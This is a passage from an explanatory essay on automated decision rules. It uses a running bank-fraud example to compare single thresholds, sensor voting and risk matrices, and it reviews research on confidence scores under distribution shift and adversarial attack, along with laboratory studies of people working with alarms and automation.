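The vote still improves on a single sensor, but by a factor of 8 instead of 34. Most of the remaining false triggers come from the shared cause, and adding more sensors with the same weakness would not remove them.

Stricter voting also misses more real events. If each sensor detects 90% of them, and the misses are independent, the options are:

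| Rule | False triggers, independent | False triggers, a tenth shared | Real events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.03 | 0.028 | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 27.1% |

Requiring all three appears very good in the second column. But when a tenth of the failures are shared, it is only slightly better than requiring two of three at avoiding false triggers, and it misses nearly ten times as many real events.

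The gain matters a great deal to the bank because fraud is rare. Among a million payments with 150 frauds, one detector with these error rates would freeze about 10,000 honest customers and catch 135 frauds. Requiring two of three independent detectors to agree would freeze about 300 honest customers and catch 146 frauds, so one freeze in three would be right. If the detectors shared a tenth of their false triggers, the same rule would freeze about 1,240 honest customers, and only one freeze in ten would be right. A single model that took all three signals as inputs could match this rule if it had learned how often they fail together.

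The "tenth" is a rate for accidental failures, but an attacker can cause the shared failure whenever he likes. If all three of the bank's detectors rely on the same record of which phone a customer uses, a thief who forges that record deceives all three, and the vote protects no better than a single detector. Someone who wants a competitor's account frozen could instead plant a false report in a database that feeds all three. Kondratyev and colleagues similarly point out that duplicate sensors with the same clock, power supply or obstruction add less resilience than sensors of different kinds. Voting can even do harm, as it did on an airliner where two frozen sensors outvoted the one that worked.

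### A boat that scores its own position estimate

A vote compares signals with each other. A matrix can also include a separate judgement of whether the inputs are good enough to act on, which is what Kondratyev and colleagues built into their mooring system. It has one score for navigation risk, such as the chance of hitting the berth too fast, and one for the integrity of the information. To judge integrity, the system calculates a bound that its position error should not exceed and compares it with a limit for the current phase. The limit is 2.0 metres in the channel but 0.5 metres in final docking. In outline, the rule is:

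| | Information reliable | Information doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Low navigation risk | Act automatically under supervision | Restrict automatic action |
| High navigation risk | Intervene, for instance by slowing down | Ask the operator to take over, and hold or make the safest manoeuvre |

When the risk is moderate and the information is reliable, the system recommends an action or corrects the boat's course under supervision. In the top right-hand cell, the risk may look low only because a sensor is wrong.

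The researchers tested the system on one workboat over five days in June 2026. They made 40 runs and in 16 of them introduced a fault, such as a lost satellite signal or a covered camera. The average integrity risk rose from 0.210 to 0.615 during faults. The system flagged all 64 records taken during faults and none of the other 416, though the 64 records come from only 16 events. In one docking run with both the ultrasonic sensors and the cameras impaired, it aborted at five consecutive decision points. The log contains no unsafe automatic actions.

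The check on the inputs failed once. When the boat lost its satellite signal, its true position error was 1.659 metres, more than the calculated bound. This did no harm because the error was still below the 2.0-metre limit, but the second score is supposed to rule out bounds that are too small.

Whether the second score led to better actions is less clear. Navigation risk also rose during faults, from 0.412 to 0.680. Since its calculation includes uncertainty about the boat's position, a single threshold on navigation risk might have caught some of the same faults. Kondratyev and colleagues did not replay the recordings under a fixed rule, and they do not claim that their policy is superior. All the runs with faults took place in bad weather, and all the others in calm or moderate conditions. Only two operators took part, and the faults did not include deliberately forged signals or several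 kinds of shared power and network failure. The experiment is too small to show much more than that such a matrix can work on a real boat.

### Cox's objection

The best-known criticism of tables of this kind is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). It concerns the matrices managers use to rank hazards, but a decision table with bands for score and amount has the same structure. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu retell Cox's central example in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015). Frequency and severity each have two levels. A hazard that is low on both is rated "low", one that is high on both is rated "high", and the rest are rated "medium". The true risk is frequency times severity. Cox then supposes that more severe hazards are rarer, with frequency = z − severity for a constant z.

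Suppose z is 0.75 and both cut-offs are 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 has a risk of 0.09 and is rated "medium". A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 has a larger risk, 0.14, but is rated "low". Every "medium" hazard on this line has a risk below 0.125, and every "low" one has a risk above 0.125. A manager choosing between a "medium" and a "low" hazard would always be wrong to deal with the "medium" one first, but would be right half the time by tossing a coin. Vatanpour and colleagues add that severe hazards are usually rarer, because people have already worked to prevent them.

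The reversal does not depend on that line. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example with two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the ten-pound spill counts as more severe and gets the higher overall rating, even though the smaller spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

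The invented bank's table has the same fault. Suppose the scores are true probabilities of fraud and the bank refunds the full amount of any fraud. A €50,000 payment with a score of 0.49 and no second signal falls in a "leave" cell, though its expected loss is €24,500. A €100 payment with a score of 0.91 falls in a "hold" cell, though its expected loss is only €91.

Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) explains one of Cox's conditions for a sound matrix, that a small change in an input should not move a hazard from the lowest category to the highest. The bank's table does well on this, since crossing any one boundary changes the response by at most one step. So a table's responses can change gradually from cell to cell and still put two payments in badly the wrong order.

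Defenders of risk matrices have two main replies. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk-management practitioner, accepts that matrices can mislead when their users are inexperienced or biased, but values them for prompting discussion and giving quick, fairly consistent results. Automated action mostly loses the benefit of discussion, because software can freeze an account without anyone discussing it first. Talbot also answers Cox, arguing that the faults come from badly designed matrices and that hardly anyone uses one with only four cells. But the bank's table has twelve cells and still puts the €50,000 payment in the wrong one. Bad design also seems to be common. According to JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, most of the papers in one review had inconsistently coloured matrices, with some "red" cells less risky than some "yellow" ones.

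Vatanpour and colleagues tested the objection on twelve infections that Canadian patients could have caught from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix put none of the twelve in the wrong order. The researchers could produce a reversal only by adding invented hazards that fitted the trend in the data. Two of these, with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated "medium", while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated "low". They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. In automated action, the matrix does determine the decision. The test is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers judged the severities themselves, on a scale from 10 to 100,000, so the "true" risks are partly guesswork.

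### The price of more cells

Finer cells would reduce these errors, but each cell would have less data. Every extra yes-or-no input doubles the number of cells. The 100 outcomes that were too few to settle a single cut-off would average about eight per cell across twelve cells. Even if a cell had ten outcomes, nine of them frauds, the true fraud rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, and rates within that range could justify quite different actions.

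More cells also mean more boundaries, which engineers as well as thieves can exploit. Krisper describes a safety standard for cars in which engineers rate how often a dangerous situation arises. One rank is for a few times a year and the next is for once a month or more, so it isn't clear where something that happens every two months belongs. Choosing the lower rank in a borderline case can lower the required safety level from D to C, which Krisper says halves the development effort. This gives an engineer with a deadline a reason to prefer the lower rank.

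The bank knows the amount of a payment, but many other measures of severity are guesses. In the mooring system, severe hazards initially get a weight of 1.0, moderate ones 0.6 and advisory ones 0.3. Kondratyev and colleagues did no overall sensitivity analysis of these weights and warn that changing them could alter the system's response in cases near a boundary.

Matrices also tend to send more work to people. The bank's old rule sent no payments to investigators before acting, while three of the twelve cells in its new table do. On the boat, the system was in "recommendation" mode at 210 of 480 decision points. A referral helps only if someone has time to review it properly.

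A written table may be harder to read and dispute than it seems. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues randomly assigned 1,426 members of the British public to read about flood risks in a short text or in one of three kinds of matrix. On 18 questions that involved comparing risks, people with the standard matrix got 7.6 right on average and people with the text got 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Each step on the matrix's scales stood for a fivefold increase. In a second experiment with 1,273 people, numbering the steps 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 raised the average from 7.6 to 10.4.

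### Filling the cells from a payoff table

Cox's objection applies most strongly to tables that people fill in by habit or copy from an old manual, and much less to tables whose cells are calculated from costs and probabilities. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) shows how to do this calculation for weather warnings.

Taggart and Wilke start by showing how a conventional matrix can lead to a warning for the less risky of two forecasts. Suppose one forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. If a warning requires at least a 10% chance in any one category, only the second forecast triggers it, although the first has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. Taggart and Wilke fix this by changing the categories to "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme".

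They then derive the cut-offs for an imaginary town on a river. At three metres the water covers a causeway, and the residents consider a missed flood as bad as a false alarm, so the town should warn at a probability of 50%. At four metres a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a cut-off of 25%. At six metres a miss is four times as bad, which gives 20%. The formula is the same as for the bank's 900/(900 + L). The town can use the same ratios afterwards to score its warnings and check whether a new forecasting system improves them. At the 20% cut-off, for example, a miss counts 0.8 and a false alarm 0.2.

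Applied to the bank's table, this approach shows that some cells are too wide to have a right answer. Take the cell for scores below 0.5, amounts of €1,000 or more, and no second signal, where the table's answer is "leave". With the costs assumed above:

| Payment | Cost of leaving | Cost of holding | Cost of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3,000, p = 0.00015 | €0.45 | €5 | €900 |
| €3,000, p = 0.05 | €150 | €35 | €855 |
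| €50,000, p = 0.49 | €24,500 | €4,903 | €459 |

The three payments in this cell each need a different action, so no single entry can be right for all of them. The bank could divide the cell or calculate the costs for each payment, much as the computed table in ACAS X does for aircraft.

A matrix built this way is ordinary decision theory with more inputs, and a defender of the single threshold has no reason to object to it. A matrix filled in by habit may work well, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to. Even a calculated matrix depends on accurate probabilities. If fraud becomes rarer, the scores will be too high in every cell, as they would be with a single threshold, unless another input reveals the change.

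## Experiments on models with shifted and manipulated inputs

Researchers test a confidence score on changed inputs by training a model on one set of cases, altering the inputs or taking new ones from elsewhere, and checking whether the model's high-confidence answers are still right more often than its low-confidence ones.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on shifted data. According to Doku's summary in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), they found that methods that looked reasonable on familiar data could fail badly on shifted data, and that ensembles, which combine several separately trained models, were often among the most robust. Later researchers have looked for the causes of these failures and for second signals that are more reliable.

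### How far real scores fall short

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a selective classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but always abstains on its mistakes first. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases. The ideal version could answer 80% of them without an error. If it had to answer 90%, some answers would be wrong, and its accuracy on the answered cases would be 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. In general, if overall accuracy is a and coverage (the share of cases answered) is c, the ideal accuracy is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger.

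The *selective classification gap* at a given coverage is the ideal accuracy minus the real one. If the real model gets 93% right among the 80% of cases it is most confident about, the gap there is 7 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- Noise in the cases themselves. Two payments may match in every recorded detail although only one is fraudulent, and no score can separate them.
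- Limits of the model, which may be too simple to learn the best available rule.
- Ranking error. The score places some cases that the model gets wrong above others that it gets right.
- Sampling noise, because the operator sets the threshold and measures accuracy on a limited number of cases.
- Imperfect training and distribution shift, which they group together as practical slack.

According to Rabanser and Papernot's theorem, the gap is at most the sum of these terms, but the term for the model's limits needs correcting. They define it as the average of |η_h − η|, where η is the probability that the true answer is "yes" and η_h is the probability that the classifier's answer is right. Suppose that "yes" has a 30% chance in every case and the classifier always answers "yes". At 30% coverage the ideal accuracy is 1 and the real accuracy is 0.3, so the gap is 0.7. The noise term is 0.3, because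 even the best classifier, which always answers "no", is wrong that often. The model term is zero because η_h and η are both 0.3, and the ranking error is zero because all the cases are alike. In a large sample the terms add up to 0.3, which is less than the gap they are supposed to limit.

The theorem holds if the model term compares η_h with the best classifier's chance of being right, which is 0.7 here. The model term is then 0.4, and the sum is 0.7. But with that correction, the noise and model terms always add up to the whole error rate among the answered cases, so the bound can be much larger than the gap. The bound is more useful as a list of causes than as an exact breakdown of the gap. The experiments measure the gap directly and do not depend on the formula.

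### Why recalibration changes so little

An order-preserving recalibration cannot separate the bank's travellers from its thieves when both score 0.95. It also leaves the gap unchanged, because the ranking stays the same and the model still answers the same cases at any given coverage.

Temperature scaling is a slight exception, because it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. This requires at least three possible answers, so it cannot happen when the only answers are "fraud" and "no fraud". In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512. Dividing their outputs by 3 changes these to 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now has the higher confidence. Such swaps occur only with an unusual pattern of outputs.

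Rabanser and Papernot tested this on small photographs in 100 categories, using three sizes of network. Temperature scaling made the networks better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging their answers changed the order of the cases.

They also trained a second, small network to predict the first one's mistakes from its internal features. If the second network predicts mistakes better than the first one's confidence does, that confidence leaves out something the first network has already computed. The second network's predictions were barely better on an easier set of photographs with ten categories, but much better than an ordinary network's confidence on the 100 categories and on photographs of different car models. The improvement was consistently small only for ensembles. A bank could run the same check on its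 fraud model before adding columns to a table, since a better score from the existing inputs may be enough.

No confidence score can help much with noisy cases. In a smaller experiment, Rabanser and Papernot gave exam questions to Gemma 3, a language model from Google. The gap, averaged over all coverages, was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

The distribution-shift experiments used CIFAR-10C, which contains small photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. They also used Camelyon17, where a model learns to detect cancer in tissue images and is then tested on images from a different hospital system. As the shifts became stronger, the gap widened and abstention no longer reliably removed the hard cases, leaving some confident answers that were wrong.

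Part of this widening would happen even if the score sorted cases as well as before, because a model that makes more mistakes has more of them that the score can rank above correct answers. If a model abstains at random, its gap is 5 points when it is 95% accurate and measured at 95% coverage, and 30 points when it is 70% accurate and measured at 70% coverage. The gap also compares models at the same coverage, which assumes that someone resets the threshold after the shift. The invented bank leaves its threshold at 0.9, so a shift may also change how many accounts it freezes.

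### When a higher threshold makes things worse

A bank that raises its threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 expects a larger share of its freezes to be correct. According to Doku, this expectation holds at every threshold if and only if there is no *inversion*, a band of scores in which the system is right more often than it is above the band.

To prove this, suppose the threshold rises from a to b. The cases above a consist of those between a and b and those above b, so accuracy above a is a weighted average of the accuracy in these two groups. This average is higher than the accuracy above b exactly when the lower group is more accurate than the upper one, so raising the threshold reduces accuracy only in that case.

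Suppose that 90 of 100 payments scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 are fraudulent, but only 80 of 100 payments scoring above 0.9 are. Raising the threshold for freezing payments from 0.8 to 0.9 would then lower the share of correct freezes from 85% to 80%. Thieves could produce this pattern by designing their payments to score just under a cut-off of 0.9.

The condition is easy to check on past cases, but a rule can meet it and still be of little use. Doku tested a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways. Its accuracy rose with every increase in the threshold and reached 98.6%, but by then only 0.9% of the cases were left.

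A designer can also create an inversion by accident. Doku first scored customers in a set of advertising data using weights set by hand. In the low-confidence tier, 9.31% of customers went on to buy, compared with 6.92% in the middle tier. A logistic regression on the same inputs removed the inversion. An organisation that fills in a decision table by hand could make the same mistake, and the same check on past cases would find it.

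### Missing data and a changed world

Doku's main claim is about why inversions occur. The paper writes an outcome as f(x) + g(x, t) + ε, where f is the stable part, such as a person's usual taste, g is the part that depends on time and circumstances, and ε is chance. A system may be uncertain because it has too few observations to estimate f, as with a new bank customer, or because g has changed, as with a customer of ten years who has just moved abroad. The number of past payments is a sensible confidence score for the first problem. It can mislead for the second, because the bank has plenty of records of how the customer behaved before the move.

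Doku tested this on MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings. A model predicted each rating, and the system abstained on the predictions with the lowest confidence. When the test users were new to the system, the number of earlier ratings for a film worked well as a confidence score. Abstaining on the least certain quarter of the predictions reduced the root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, from 1.057 to 1.012.

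The result was different when Doku trained the model on early ratings and tested it on later ones. The confidence score was now the smaller of two counts, the user's earlier ratings and the film's. The table shows the error for this score and several alternatives:

| Basis for abstaining | No abstention | 10% left out | 25% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |
| Number of earlier ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
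| How recent the ratings are | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Number and recency, in a logistic regression | 1.027 | 1.035 | 1.043 |
| Disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

The average error was higher when the system abstained on the quarter of predictions with the fewest earlier ratings than when it abstained on none. Doku counted how often the error rose when the system abstained on a further 5% of cases. The error rose at three of the five steps when the system chose cases by rating count, the same number as when it chose them at random. Choosing by recency or disagreement did better, but neither reduced the error at every step.

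These differences are small. Random abstention alone moved the error between 1.024 and 1.028, so a single rise or fall means little. The pattern is clearer in the right-hand column, where using disagreement among models reduced the error and using rating counts increased it.

The fourth row is the most relevant to decision matrices. Recency alone helped a little, but adding the rating counts made the error worse than with no abstention. When Doku combined the same inputs using a method based on decision trees, the counts had the most influence on the result and again made it worse. An extra input would not hurt an ideal rule, which would ignore it when it was misleading, but a rule fitted to limited data may not learn to do so.

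Re-estimating the cut-offs did not help either. Doku divided the later ratings into four blocks of 5,000 and reset the cut-offs for each block using the one before. When the system abstained on 15% of cases, the average error was 1.032, compared with 1.028 for fixed cut-offs. Nearly all of this difference came from the first block, which had no earlier block to use. In the other three, the two methods differed by at most 0.001. This fits Doku's explanation that the shift had changed the order of the cases, which a new cut-off cannot restore.

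Some organisations train a model to recognise "exceptional" cases and send those to a person. Doku found that such a model also got worse on the later film ratings. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen large error above a randomly chosen smaller one fell from 71% on the training data to 62% on the later ratings (guessing would give 50%). The share of errors above the original cut-off for "exceptional" rose from 5% to 14%. Predicted errors were still a better basis for abstaining than a count of old ratings. When the system used them to leave out a quarter of the cases, the average error fell from 1.027 to 1.016.

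Doku acknowledges that the evidence of failure comes mainly from this one set of film ratings, and that nobody tested the rules on live users. The evidence shows that a sensible-looking confidence score can become useless after the inputs shift, but not how often this happens in banks or hospitals.

### Adding the distance from familiar cases

Some networks assign very high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data, so distance from that data is an obvious second signal. Heng and Soh tested several versions of this signal, using as the classifier a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They ran the tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on six related collections that include sketches, artistic renditions and damaged photographs. Most of the tests mixed original and shifted images.

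Their measure is 0 for an ideal order of cases and 1 for abstaining at random:

| Score | ImageNet alone | Average of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.542 | 0.387 |
| Margin between the two highest raw outputs | 0.246 | 0.200 |
| Distance from the nearest training examples | 0.643 | 0.474 |
| Distance from correctly classified examples, compared with distance from misclassified ones | 0.230 | 0.225 |
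| The margin and this comparison of distances, added together | 0.187 | 0.163 |

The combined score was the best in both columns, so a second signal helped. But most of the improvement over the ordinary confidence score came from scoring the model's outputs by the margin instead of the highest probability, which reduced the average from 0.387 to 0.200. Adding distance reduced it by a further 0.037.

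Distance also helped on ImageNet alone, where it reduced the measure by 0.059, so it seems to have improved the score in general rather than specifically under shift. On shifted product reviews from Amazon, the best combination reduced the measure only from 0.401 to 0.387. Since the combined score still has a single cut-off, these results are as much evidence for a better single score as for a second input.

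In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to classify small photographs into ten categories, and it got 92.92% of new ones right. Despite its name, the paper contains no test of distribution shift, as Gogulapati says plainly. Gogulapati compared two scores based on the network's output probabilities with a third based on distance from a typical example of the predicted category. The first two were the highest probability and entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the categories. Gogulapati found that distance made the score worse.

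A score combining entropy and the highest probability ranked a random mistake as less trustworthy than a random correct answer 92.35% of the time. When Gogulapati added distance to the score, this fell to 88.14%. Performance worsened most among the most trusted answers. The most trusted half of the test images contained 8 mistakes when ranked by entropy alone and 34 when ranked by all three signals.

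The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Gogulapati measured only an image's distance from correctly classified examples. In Heng and Soh's tests, plain distance also did worse than ordinary confidence, but it helped once they compared the distance from cases the model had got right with the distance from cases it had got wrong. This comparison can help because an unusual image may still be easy to classify, while an ordinary one may resemble many earlier mistakes. Gogulapati used one network, one training run and one collection of photographs, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

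ShiftGuard also shows that a poor second signal can raise the amount of data an operator needs. Gogulapati looked for thresholds that would, with 95% confidence, keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%. With 1,000 labelled images to check thresholds against, a threshold on entropy alone could accept 84.8% of the test images, and one on the score combining all three signals could accept 80.6%. With 250 labelled images, the entropy threshold could still accept 70.8%, but no threshold on the three-signal score met the standard. This difference would matter to a bank that gets its labels from customers disputing payments, which can take months. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the ones used for the check.

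### A video with two thirds of its frames missing

Language models can output their confidence in words or numbers, which gives an operator a score even without access to the model's internal features. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested whether such a score falls when the model has less information. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer. It first received up to 18 frames from each video and later only 6.

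Average confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804, while the median stayed at 0.9. Ortiz also measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the five answer options, and this measure rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when its evidence is insufficient.

These figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because many questions could be answered without the missing frames. The error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so a well-calibrated model should have lowered its confidence by about 4 points, not by two thirds. This model lowered its stated confidence by about 3 points.

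The single threshold also held up quite well:

| Threshold of 0.71 | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Errors among the answers | 9.4% | 9.3% |

The threshold kept errors at about 9% without any adjustment, but it led to ten more abstentions per hundred questions, which matters if a person has to deal with each one. In Ortiz's main illustration of overconfidence, answering required seeing how one dog held another down. The model answered correctly with 18 frames but wrongly with 6. Its confidence in the wrong answer was 0.70, so the threshold of 0.71 would have stopped it.

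Removing half of the video gives better support for Ortiz's conclusion. When the model received only frames from the first half, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average confidence, measured from the answer probabilities, fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The model's overconfidence therefore grew from about 5 points to about 9. An operator relying on the confidence score would have had little sign that half the video was missing.

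Ortiz proposes limiting a model's confidence to what the available evidence can support, but has not yet built such a limit. A simple version would add the number of frames as an input to a decision matrix, so that the system would refer any question with fewer than 12 frames, for instance, whatever the model's confidence. This might cause unnecessary referrals, since the model answered most questions correctly with 6 frames. An operator would have to compare the limit with the single threshold, which already kept errors at 9%.

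### Making a model confident about its mistakes

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that an attacker can damage a model's confidence scores without changing any of its answers. Very small changes to photographs lowered a network's confidence in its correct answers and raised its confidence in its wrong ones. In one example, the network's confidence that a pair of binoculars was a tank rose above its confidence that a real tank was a tank.

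Under the strongest attack tested on EfficientNet, a widely used image classifier, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong, although overall accuracy had not changed. The attack also worked on ensembles, on a method that runs one network many times with random parts switched off, and on SelectiveNet, a network designed to abstain. The attacker did not need to know how the network worked.

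An operator who watches only overall accuracy would miss this attack. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wanted to ruin the lender would try to make the model most confident that people who will default will repay. The lender could notice by tracking accuracy among the loans it approved, but only after borrowers had begun to default.

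A large attack is harder because the attacker has to know which of the model's answers are right. At the invented bank, a thief knows that his own payments are fraudulent but cannot alter those of honest customers. His best move is simply to lower the fraud scores of his own payments. If he lowers the score of a €5,000 payment from 0.95 to 0.6, the single threshold lets it through, but the bank's table still holds it or sends it to an investigator. If he brings the score below 0.5, the table also lets the payment through unless another bank has reported the receiving account. Galil and El-Yaniv did not test a rule of this kind.

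### Too much doubt

An attacker who lowers a system's confidence can overload its reviewers, even though the system acts less often. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day, 100 of them normally fall below the threshold, and reviewers can check exactly 100. If an attacker pushes the confidence of 200 correct answers below the threshold, the queue grows to 300. Reviewers who choose cases at random will then check, on average, only a third of the original 100. A decision matrix with "review" cells has the same weakness.

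The operator may also have reasons to exaggerate doubt. Rabanser and Papernot warn of *strategic abstention*, where an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse to defer decisions about people it would prefer not to serve. A bank could assign unusually low confidence to loan applications from one district and send them all to a slow review, so that each delay would look like caution. Selective classifiers may also abstain more often on some groups than on others without anyone intending it.

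Rabanser and Papernot recommend that operators report the gap separately for each group and document what happens to the cases the system defers. Both measures apply beyond single thresholds. A decision matrix may make biased treatment easier to spot if people can read its cells, but the same bias can remain hidden in the score that selects the cell.

### Adding costs to the counts

None of these experiments measures what a mistake costs, so they cannot say which rule a bank or hospital should choose. It is possible to add costs to Gogulapati's results as an illustration. Suppose that each case the system refers to a person costs €30, that the person is always right, and that each wrong answer the system acts on costs €900. For the 10,000 test images, the totals are:

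| Share of cases the system decides | Entropy alone | All three signals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €157,200 | €180,600 |
| 70% | €128,700 | €189,900 |
| 80% | €148,200 | €213,900 |
| 90% | €282,900 | €287,400 |

Entropy alone is cheaper in every row, and would be at any positive cost per mistake, because it makes fewer mistakes with the same number of referrals. The best coverage, however, depends on the costs. The entropy threshold that Gogulapati's method selected for the 5% target accepted 8,482 images, of which 174 were misclassified. At these prices it would cost about €202,000, more than one and a half times as much as deciding 70% of the cases automatically. A 5% error target doesn't take into account whether the last few thousand automatic decisions were worth making.

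### Scores that come from the same input

Gogulapati's test images rank in almost exactly the same order by entropy as by highest probability, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000. A decision matrix that required both scores to be favourable would therefore act on nearly the same cases as one that used a single score, even though the two scores would appear to corroborate each other.

Heng and Soh found something similar when they combined signals. Their best distance score alone gave an average error rate of 5.89% across all coverages and all seven collections. Adding another distance score raised the error rate to 6.16%, while adding the margin between the model's outputs lowered it to 5.01%. The margin helped because it used different information from the distance scores.

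Even distance and output margin come from the same photograph, so one blurred or altered image can spoil both. Shared causes like this make a vote among sensors less useful than it looks. In Ortiz's experiment, neither the model's stated confidence nor its answer probabilities fell nearly as steeply as the number of frames. A count of the frames received would have shown the loss at once, because it does not depend on the model's output.

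The bank's table gets such outside information from another bank's report about the receiving account. To find out whether this information helps, researchers would need to test the best available single score and the full table on the same shifted or altered payments, with the same four actions and costs. The experiments described here mostly compare one score with another on photographs, and the system can only answer or abstain.

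## Laboratory research on people working with automation

Most rules for automated action send some cases to a person, such as those in the "review" cells of the bank's table, so their results depend on how well that person responds. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested how people respond to imperfect alarms and advice, mostly in simulated cockpits, ships and chemical plants. They have found that people both follow wrong advice and ignore correct advice.

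### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. At the decision stage, for example, a system with low automation suggests several actions, while one with high automation chooses an action and carries it out unless someone vetoes it in time.

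At the bank, the software gathers the details of a payment, analyses them to produce a score, picks a cell in the table and carries out the action. For a payment in a "review" cell, it completes only the first two stages and leaves the rest to the investigator.

Under the model, designers should first consider how each level of automation would affect people's workload, their awareness of what is going on, their skills, and whether they would stop checking the system. They should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do. A bank could follow this advice by fully automating the scoring but leaving account freezes to people.

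Decisions are harder to automate than analysis because they depend on values as well as facts. A doctor and a computer may estimate the same chance that a patient has a disease but reach different decisions about surgery, because they assign different weights to the harm of an unnecessary operation.

### When the software should act alone

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) compare a person and a machine by expected value. The calculation requires each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the base rate of failures, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones.

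Suppose the bank has 1,000 payments of €8,100 each, 100 of them fraudulent. The software catches 99% of the frauds but flags 20% of the honest payments. As before, a wrong freeze costs €900, a review costs €30, and the investigator catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest payments.

Psychologists measure how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart by d′, which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The software's d′ is 3.17 and the investigator's is 2.93, so the software is the more sensitive of the two. The costs are:

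| Who decides | Frauds missed | Honest accounts frozen | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 180 | €170,100 |
| Investigator | 10 | 45 | €151,500 |
| Investigator, for payments the software flags | 10.9 | 9 | €104,800 |
| Software with a stricter threshold | 6.4 | 45 | €92,300 |

The software should not act alone at its current threshold, because its wrong freezes cost €162,000. Having the investigator check every payment is cheaper, and having her check only the payments the software flags is cheaper still.

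But the last row is the cheapest. It assumes the same d′ of 3.17 and a threshold that flags only 5% of honest payments. The bank should therefore try a better threshold before it concludes that the decision needs a person. (The calculation assumes that the scores of honest and fraudulent payments follow normal curves of equal width.)

The third row also depends on the assumptions that the investigator is equally accurate whether or not the software has already flagged the payment and that her errors are independent of the software's.

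### Alarms that are usually false

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) examines car collision warnings that rely on imperfect sensors. Because collisions are rare, as card fraud is, most alarms from even a sensitive system can be false.

People respond less often to alarms that are usually wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In hospitals it is part of alarm fatigue. In a 2014 experiment by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, the share of participants who responded to nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the chance that an alarm was right rose from 0.5 to 0.9. When that chance was below 0.4, many more participants ignored nearly all alarms.

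Between these extremes, people often match how often they respond to how often the alarm is right. If an alarm is right 70% of the time, they respond to it about 70% of the time. This is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who always responds is right 70% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 70% of alarms is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

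Engineers often set low alarm thresholds because a missed failure seems worse than a false alarm. But if the false alarms lead users to ignore real ones, the system and its users together may miss more failures than they would with a higher threshold.

### Graded alarms

One possible remedy is an alarm that tells people how likely it is to be right, for example with a red light for a probable fault and an amber one for a possible fault. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested such a display on people who did a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal. They concluded that graded alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to the load. However, the study had only four participants, and the graded alarms beat ordinary ones only when the workload was high.

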